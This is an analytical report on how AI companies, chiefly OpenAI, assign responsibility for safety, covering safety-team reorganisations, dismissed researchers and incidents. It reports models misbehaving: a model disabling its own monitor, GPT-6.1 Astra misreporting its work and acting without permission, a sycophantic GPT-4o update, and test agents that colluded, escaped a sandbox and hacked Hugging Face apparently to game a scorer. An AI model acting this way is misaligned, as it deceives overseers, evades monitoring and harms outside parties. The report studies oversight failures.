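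These studies explain well how someone can hold a title and still lack power, but they can't establish how often this happens. Their samples are small, and an ethics worker who loses an argument for good reasons may also feel powerless. The studies also give less space to the executives who made the trade-offs.

The obstacles probably don't affect all of today's safety teams equally. Cybersecurity testers can support their concerns with test scores, and their company's safety framework may require safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Staff who worry about flattery or subtle deception have less to support their concerns. Both groups face launch pressure, which may have grown as companies release models more often.

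An outsider can start checking whether a safety team has authority to match its duties by looking at the verbs in the company's published rules. If the team may "review", "advise" and "recommend" but not approve, spend or stop, somebody else holds the power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a mixed case, since it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold but only recommends whether to release it. Rules can also overstate a team's power, because a team with a formal right to delay a release may be afraid to use it. Outsiders would need records of past decisions to find out.

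### Warnings fade on the way up

Even a team whose advice carries weight has to get that advice to the person who decides. Suppose a tester discovers that a model sometimes switches off its own monitoring software. To reach the chief executive, her report must pass through her team leader, the head of safety, the head of research and the chief executive's office. If each of these four passes on a serious warning with probability 0.8, the chance that the chief executive hears about the fault is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

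In this example, warnings can be lost without anyone hiding them. A team leader may think the fault is already fixed, and the head of research may leave it out of a crowded summary. Each person passes on four out of five warnings and can honestly claim a good record, but most warnings never arrive. In this version of the problem of many hands, several small omissions cause the harm.

Suppose the tester can also write directly to the chief executive, and this message gets through with probability 0.8. The warning is then lost only if both routes fail, which happens about 12% of the time (0.59 × 0.2). The table compares this change with others.

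| Arrangement | Chance that the warning arrives |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each at 0.8 | 41% |
| One of the four layers improved to 0.95 | 49% |
| One layer removed | 51% |
| Four layers plus a direct channel at 0.5 | 70% |
| Four layers plus a direct channel at 0.8 | 88% |

In this example, adding even an unreliable direct channel helps more than improving or removing a single layer. But the calculation assumes that the two routes fail independently, and fear can keep the tester from using either. If the tester is too frightened to say anything in one case out of five, the 88% falls to about 71%.

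Such fear is common. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% of them could recall at least one important concern they felt unable to raise with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued. This suggests that a warning may be lost before it reaches even the first layer, but the sample is small and none of the interviewees was testing an AI model, so the 85% can't replace the invented 0.8.

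A direct channel also has a drawback, because it bypasses layers of management that exist partly to filter out mistakes and minor problems. If testers raised 50 concerns a year and sent all of them through both management and the direct channel, the chief executive would receive about 44 instead of 20, and might start skimming them. A company could avoid this by reserving the channel for faults that testers think should delay a release. The probabilities also don't account for warnings becoming vaguer as they are passed up. "The model disables its monitor" can become "some monitoring issues remain" after two rounds of summarising, so the chief executive can receive a warning without learning how serious the problem is.

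The best sign that a warning weakened on its way up the company is a gap between when someone first wrote down the danger and when it first appeared in papers for the chief executive or the board. Outsiders usually learn these dates only through a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Before an incident, they can check whether staff have a direct channel to the top and whether the company publishes how often they use it. California requires large developers to share employees' reports with directors every quarter, which should at least make it easier to establish when a danger reached the board.

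### The team becomes a substitute for attention

Creating a safety team can lead everyone else to think less about safety. In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often felt that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were not theirs to answer. They worked on parts of larger systems and thought somebody else had the knowledge, power or duty to deal with possible harms.

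This attitude is dangerous where ordinary engineering choices affect safety. The people who tune the graders in reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, and a small safety team can't inspect every grader. Suppose 200 engineers each spend an hour a week looking for such faults, then stop when the company hires four full-time specialists. The total time spent on the problem falls from 200 hours a week to about 160, and the people who know each grader best are no longer looking. The specialists may be good enough at the job to make the change worthwhile, but the company should know that it is making a trade-off.

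A chief executive who has hired a respected head of safety may stop asking about safety tests, reasonably thinking that she hired someone to handle them. She is then less likely to notice if the head of safety has too few staff.

Sometimes a team exists mainly for show. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. When the structures get in the way, organisations separate them from what staff do every day, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid inspecting the results too closely. An AI company that did this would publish a safety framework and appoint a committee while its product teams kept to their existing schedule.

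Decoupling can happen without anyone lying, even if the committee works hard and the chief executive believes in it. The workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described something close to this, with policies, practices and outcomes that had diverged. Their accounts show that staff experienced decoupling, but not that executives planned it.

Microsoft is a possible example. In 2023 it closed its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI, according to the newsletter Platformer. It kept a separate office that wrote the rules. Microsoft said it was still increasing its investment in responsible AI, and other staff may have taken over the team's work. If they didn't, fewer people were left to turn the rules into product decisions.

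Specialist posts can have a real effect, though the best evidence comes from another field. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which policies increased the share of women and Black employees in management. Making particular people responsible, through diversity staff, committees and formal plans, led to the broadest gains. Diversity training and evaluations were the least effective on their own, but worked better in organisations that had also made someone responsible. A safety team may likewise make other measures more effective. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company can't count the disasters it prevented as easily as an employer can count its managers.

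Broken promises are the easiest sign of decoupling for an outsider to find. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results, and anyone could compare the commitment with the release. But one broken promise may be an oversight. A more demanding test is to ask the company for examples of products it changed or launches it rescheduled because of something the safety team found. A company that has employed a safety team for years should be able to give several. If only the safety team has safety goals, and product managers' bonuses depend entirely on launches and revenue, engineers have probably learned that safety is someone else's job.

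### The specialist takes the fall

After a serious failure, the specialist may be the only person who faces punishment. AI companies have little history of this, but two well-known cases in computer security support different conclusions.

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, was Uber's chief security officer when hackers contacted the company in November 2016. They had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the commission or the people affected.

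Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later and fired Sullivan. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

The jury convicted Sullivan for his own part in hiding the breach, not for failing to prevent it. But he had told Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, and evidence at the trial indicated that Kalanick had approved of treating the payment as a reward for finding a flaw. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick, and they agreed not to prosecute Uber, which had cooperated with them. The sentencing judge questioned why Kalanick hadn't been charged. Prosecutors may have lacked proof that he meant to obstruct the investigation, and knowing about a payment isn't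 enough to prove that. Even so, Kalanick could have ordered Uber to disclose the breach, and only Sullivan, his subordinate, was convicted.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's civil suit against Timothy Brown of SolarWinds was weaker from the start, and the commission eventually dropped it. To show that Brown knew the company's security was worse than investors believed, the commission quoted internal presentations in which he had described the company's critical assets as being in a "very vulnerable state". The commission didn't sue the chief executive, who had more power over the security budget.

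Sullivan's conviction gives security staff a reason not to hide incidents from investigators, which is in the public interest. But the case against Brown might teach them to write fewer candid reports, because his own warnings became evidence against him. An AI safety lead who draws that conclusion will warn executives about dangers only in conversation, which will make it easier for the executives to deny later that they knew.

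Chief executives sometimes lose their jobs along with specialists. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, lost the personal data of more than 140 million people in 2017. Its chief information officer and chief security officer left first, and the chief executive, Richard Smith, followed within two weeks. One prosecution, one civil suit and one set of departures are too few to establish what usually happens, but they suggest that a chief executive is more likely to lose a job than to face charges, while a specialist may do both.

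After an incident, an outsider can look for this by comparing everyone who approved the decision or had the power to change it with everyone who lost a job, paid a penalty or faced charges. If the first group includes the chief executive but the second includes no one above the specialist, there should be a reason, such as a lie that only the specialist told. Before any incident, an outsider can also ask whether the company would pay for its head of safety's legal defence on the same terms as its directors'. Insurers paid the Boeing directors' settlement, and a head of safety without similar cover would have more reason than those directors did to keep quiet.

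## What has happened to OpenAI's safety teams?

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff often enough to show what can happen to a safety duty when a team moves or closes. Since 2024 it has closed at least three safety teams and put both safety and security under new executives. After each change, somebody still had to do the work, control the computers and release dates, and answer for the results.

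### A promise of computing power

In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI described three safety teams. Safety Systems worked on deploying current models safely, and a new team called Preparedness would track catastrophic risks. Superalignment studied how to make superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, do what humans intend. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which approved either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability. Microsoft therefore shared authority over OpenAI's most important releases. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* leaves that authority to Sam Altman or his designate.

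In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Later accounts, such as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, describe this as 20% of the company's total, which would be a much bigger promise because the total grows as OpenAI buys more chips.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and said it was integrating its members across the company's research. We have only one side's account of the shortage, and without figures for what the team received, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured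 by then to the team's research problem. If Leike was right, he was responsible for solving a hard research problem but depended on other people for the computing power he needed.

OpenAI's board had already used its strongest power over Altman in November 2023, when it dismissed him, reportedly because directors believed he had misled them. About 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. An investigation later found that his conduct didn't require his removal, and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Directors may therefore struggle to remove a chief executive whom the staff want to keep. But the dispute wasn't about a particular safety decision, so it doesn't show that they would be unable to punish a careless release.

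Shortly after Leike left, OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman (Fortune, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee safety decisions for which he was accountable. He left the committee that September.

The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

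### The changing heads of Preparedness

Preparedness lasted longer than Superalignment, but its leaders kept changing. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's leader, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

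A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired. A committee can continue after a team leader leaves and keep the reasons for past decisions in one place. But this group's members serve one-year terms, and it only advises on releases. The people who run the tests still have to understand why earlier testers trusted or rejected a method.

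In February 2026, OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of Preparedness, but about five months later he too moved to other work.

### Altman hands over safety and security

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in the same month it recruited Scandinaro. The team had existed for 16 months, and The Next Web describes it as Superalignment's successor. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

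In March, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on fundraising, supply chains and data centres. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a second-hand account, adds that safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president.

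Later evidence supports both parts of that account. Chen told staff about the next reorganisation of safety. Employees cited in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved.

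Giving up supervision of the teams doesn't by itself transfer the final decision on releases. If Altman kept that decision, he was approving models with less contact with the people who tested them. If he gave it to Chen or Brockman, there is no known public record of the change.

Chen already had a duty that could compete with safety. When he became chief research officer in 2025, OpenAI asked him to push "the frontier in capability and safety", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*. In Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), Brockman says that he leaves decisions about research computing to "Mark or Jakob", apparently meaning Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Chen can therefore give safety researchers the computing power that Leike said he lacked, but he can also give it to a team building a more capable model.

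Brockman's duties grew quickly. An organisational chart in *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026), updated in late March, described him as spending most of his time writing code. In April he also took charge of products while Fidji Simo, who ran them, was on medical leave (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). He kept those duties when she stepped down in July. In August he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

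So Brockman was in charge of both launching products and the security work that might delay them. The EU's code of practice requires a separate executive to monitor such work, and neither he nor Chen could fill that role while running products and research. OpenAI may have given it to someone else, but the reports of the reorganisation don't identify that person.

Frenkel and colleagues report that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives by email that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could launch on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. The journalists saw messages from the exchange but don't name the executives, so readers can't tell who accepted the risk.

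### Safety moves under research

In July, Chen placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain took over as interim head and reported to Glaese, according to PYMNTS.

Chen said the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. But critics said a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

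The timing makes it harder to decide who should answer for that year's tests. Chen said that the agents' recent hacks came from one cluster of testing in May and June, according to Newsroom America, which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review* on 30 September. Heidecke ran safety systems during those months, but Jain had replaced him by the time Chen gave this explanation. Jain could explain the team's current work, but she might have had little say over decisions Heidecke made in May.

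Chen had reportedly supervised safety throughout, and he defended the company's record himself. So when a team's leader changes, someone can still answer for its earlier work if the executive above stays and accepts questions about it. However, it is Chen's superiors or the board, not journalists, who could dismiss him or cut his budget, and they would need to know what he, Heidecke and Brockman had each decided before the tests began.

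### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August OpenAI denied the Financial Times' report that it had disbanded Preparedness in July, but the two accounts largely agree about who was responsible for the team's work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

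They disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

For accountability, a team's name matters less than who can combine its results. A model might be only moderately dangerous in biology and in cybersecurity but much more dangerous when a user needs help with both. Under the new arrangement, all three groups of testers report to Jain, so she is the obvious person to notice this. OpenAI therefore helped outsiders by naming her in its reply.

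It also shows that four layers separate the testers from Altman. A warning would pass from a subject leader to Jain, then Glaese, then Chen before reaching him. The earlier example had the same number of layers, and most warnings never reached the chief executive. The Safety Advisory Group offers another route, but it too may depend on what the subject leaders choose to report.

OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August after finding that the model's cyber capabilities reached the critical threshold. The Next Web noted that the company hadn't said who made that decision. OpenAI could clearly still stop work after the reorganisation. But assessing such dangers had been Preparedness's job, and after July outsiders could no longer assume that its head had made the assessment.

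### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October. This is the best evidence that safety tests still had real influence after the reorganisation.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, but in tests it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with work without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report.

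Jain said developers face a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" in this sense, but she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The decision was probably a setback for OpenAI. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where OpenAI has often presented new models, and the company had expected to put this model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company with a "seemingly unilateral" choice to limit harm, but Jackson objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make such a choice.

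The reports attribute the decision to OpenAI and don't name the person who made it. Jain explained it publicly, but someone else may have made it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, Altman or his designate would have decided, but misleading users about completed work doesn't clearly fit any of the framework's categories, so OpenAI may have used another procedure.

Jain's team may have had the power to stop the launch, or it may have persuaded an executive who could have ignored it. Executives may also have wanted to avoid another incident after a summer of attacks and investigations. Any of these would have kept the model from the public, but they would lead to different results the next time safety staff want to stop a model that executives are determined to sell.

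### Three researchers lose their jobs

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI while METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases. Balesni tested models' alignment and had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October its research leaders added that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said that the researchers weren't dismissed for raising safety concerns, that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for doing so, and that a public exchange wouldn't resolve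 the matter. Financial Express published their full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. His posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked company secrets, which he denied.

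In their letter, Korbak and colleagues give details that somebody with access to OpenAI's records could check:

- Korbak says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an investigation for which the company was still writing the rules.
- Balesni says he coordinated his outside work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says an executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. She asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

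The executive, the IT department, METR and the board members could confirm or contradict much of this. Even if they confirmed all of it, that wouldn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI says the breach went further. OpenAI hasn't publicly described the rest, so outsiders can't judge whether it justified the dismissals.

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies hold "oversight responsibility for safety". They asked OpenAI to bring in the outside auditors it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with them.

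The researchers appealed to three oversight bodies to challenge a decision by management, but the only known public answer came from management. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed on monitoring and remained committed to outside assessors. None of the three bodies is known to have publicly replied or issued a finding, though they may have questioned management in private.

In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation into alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked there before moving to another team. It wasn't clear what information they had allegedly leaked. Companies need to protect confidential material, but safety researchers often need to show some of it to outside experts. If it is unclear what they can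 share, cautious employees may stop talking to those experts altogether.

California's protections for safety staff may not remove that uncertainty, because METR is neither a public authority nor a manager at OpenAI. An employee could have a legal right to report a dangerous model to the state but still risk dismissal for discussing it with an assessor the company had invited.

### What carried over

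Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The relationship continued, at least formally, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. But METR had lost Korbak as its technical contact, and a new contact wouldn't automatically know what OpenAI staff had already told the investigators.

The table tracks five safety duties through the changes, as far as public reports allow. It includes two leaders who left in 2024: John Schulman, who led alignment work after Superalignment closed, and Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor.

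| Duty | Known leaders | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning more capable models | Sutskever and Leike, then Schulman, later Glaese | Under Glaese, who also has research duties |
| Testing for catastrophic risks | Mądry, Candela, later Scandinaro | Separate subject leaders under Jain |
| Running safety systems | Weng, then Heidecke | Jain |
| Advising on readiness for AGI | Brundage | No successor publicly known |
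| Mission Alignment's work | Achiam | No successor publicly known |

Duties connected to testing and release usually passed to someone else. One likely reason is that OpenAI's framework requires a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, which someone has to write whatever the team is called. Advice on whether the company is ready for its own technology can stop without delaying a launch, although staff elsewhere may have continued some of it without a public title.

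A company's promises to a team may also lapse when it closes the team. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, the team's researchers moved into other groups, but that didn't settle who would control the computing power the company had promised them. Leike could complain publicly because he knew what OpenAI had promised and what his team had received. His successors might not have known either, or might have accepted less computing power when they took the job.

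Brockman told CNBC that the departures weren't "atypical" and that people examine OpenAI's more closely than other companies', according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*. He may be right, since fast-growing companies often lose executives. A departure does little harm to accountability if the company records the person's decisions and the successor knows which warnings are unresolved.

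Outsiders have found such records hard to get. The California Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. No court has tested the claim. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, had commissioned an independent one, and would continue to share information with the state.

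The new assessors may see more, but they can't publish everything they hear. Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee's account of who overruled a warning could therefore stay out of the report, even if readers learn that something is missing.

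OpenAI has disclosed more about its technical controls than about the people who use them. In November it described a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. The article doesn't identify who may give that instruction or who would have to explain a decision not to give it.

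## Who has answered when AI models misbehaved?

Since 2025, OpenAI has had to explain an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a break-in at an Australian government website. For each incident, we can ask who owned the safeguard that failed, who was warned, who publicly explained the failure, whom or what the company blamed, and what happened to anyone senior.

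In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the three incidents compared here all come from OpenAI, so any pattern may reflect one company's habits.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

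The fullest account of the causes is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked useful on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's launch review had no test for flattery. The Model Spec discouraged it, and some researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the tests that could block a launch were mostly for harm by malicious users. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody had the job of enforcing the rule against flattery before a launch.

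Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported flattery, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Even a vague complaint was a good reason to test the update for a few more days, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. The users' approval was weak evidence in this case, since people who enjoy flattery will give a flattering model high ratings. Companies understandably trust test results over a vague feeling, and OpenAI would release very few updates if it stopped every one that felt odd to somebody.

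In its review, OpenAI wrote that "we" made the launch decision, and it signed only the company's name. Altman, the chief executive, shared the review and wrote that "we missed the mark", according to ISPR's *Perils of presence*. He accepted the failure on the company's behalf, but readers can't tell whether he took part in the decision or knew about the testers' doubts. The review doesn't mention consequences for any staff.

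OpenAI changed its rules, promising to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to block launches over problems such as deception, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Its decision in 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about its own work, fits that promise, though the company may have had other reasons. OpenAI didn't say who would give the approval, so if it released another flattering model, outsiders would again not know whom to ask.

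### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox to contain them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a dated account of what its staff noticed:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to.
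- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using a message board and moving through OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after a shared software service had crashed, staff discovered that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
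- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July and told the public a day later.

OpenAI says that in early July the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But the on-call staff had identified a message board eight days before the service went offline, and the internal team had seen one about 40 days before. The leaders therefore dealt with damaged software without understanding that their agents were working together. OpenAI doesn't explain whom the internal team told in May, or who approved the restart on 7 July.

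The on-call staff's role is also unclear. OpenAI writes that they "advised" that the test did not need to stop, which suggests that somebody else could have decided otherwise, whereas Axios writes that they "determined" this. Whether they or somebody above them must explain why the test continued depends on which account is right.

It would be unfair to put most of the blame on them. The alert came from a test in which models were supposed to hack things, so alarming activity may have looked normal. They also may not have known what the other team saw in May. OpenAI identifies them only by role and doesn't criticise them.

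A more senior decision, about where to use monitoring first, also contributed to the failure. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had mostly used this on models that helped its staff write code, and much less on research tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Frenkel and colleagues reported that senior executives told two worried employees that tests had to move as quickly as possible. Those executives would be sensible people to ask about the monitoring decision.

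Another alert might have changed little, since OpenAI had received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule it introduced afterwards would probably have helped more, because staff had traced the June alert to real activity and couldn't have dismissed it as false. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and it's unclear whether OpenAI would have classed this one as severe enough.

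### Bad luck or bad training?

OpenAI gives two explanations for the attack, with different implications for its executives. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models received impossible tasks and then influenced one another. It also found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the attack, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company sees the attack as a systemic failure of alignment and security.

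A rare coincidence would partly excuse the executives, but a habit that grew over several training runs is harder to excuse because the people in charge of training could have looked for it. OpenAI says its runs are too large to ensure that every task works as intended. That fairly explains why some mistakes get through, but it is also a reason to watch for them more closely when the model is good at hacking.

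OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". People at OpenAI had reduced those safeguards for a reasonable purpose, but whoever approved the reduction also needed good evidence that the sandbox could contain the models with weaker safeguards.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It also promised to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart when a model misbehaves. This suggests at least some of those powers were unclear in May and June. The company hasn't announced a penalty for any executive. Two of the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn had worked on the investigation or with the outside investigators, but OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising concerns.

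### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, to study the attack. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

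The researchers learned much more about the agents than about the people in charge of them. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as only 7 to 13 July. The researchers' investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem.

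METR therefore couldn't determine what happened to the internal team's observation in May, and it had little evidence about the decision on 27 June. Outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of both, which METR didn't see before publication and didn't check.

METR also discloses that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the text, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions.

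OpenAI doesn't seem to have tried to obstruct the researchers. It invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. Even so, invited investigators can examine only what the company agrees to show them. An executive who wanted to avoid questions about her own decisions could welcome an investigation of the model but exclude those decisions from it.

The two accounts also differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. If METR is right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have solved the problem, and whoever allowed those tasks into the test bears more of the responsibility.

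### Can a supplier or contractor take the blame?

Some of the things that failed at OpenAI were made by others. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a software service made by JFrog, and the hacking test's developers had accidentally included impossible tasks. These problems explain part of the failure, but they don't reduce OpenAI's accountability much.

JFrog is responsible for fixing flaws in its product. However, OpenAI ran its own copy, let many test environments share the same login, and relied on the service as part of the barrier between its models and the internet. A supplier doesn't make those choices for its customers and may not know about them. OpenAI seems to accept this, since one lesson it drew from the attack is that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

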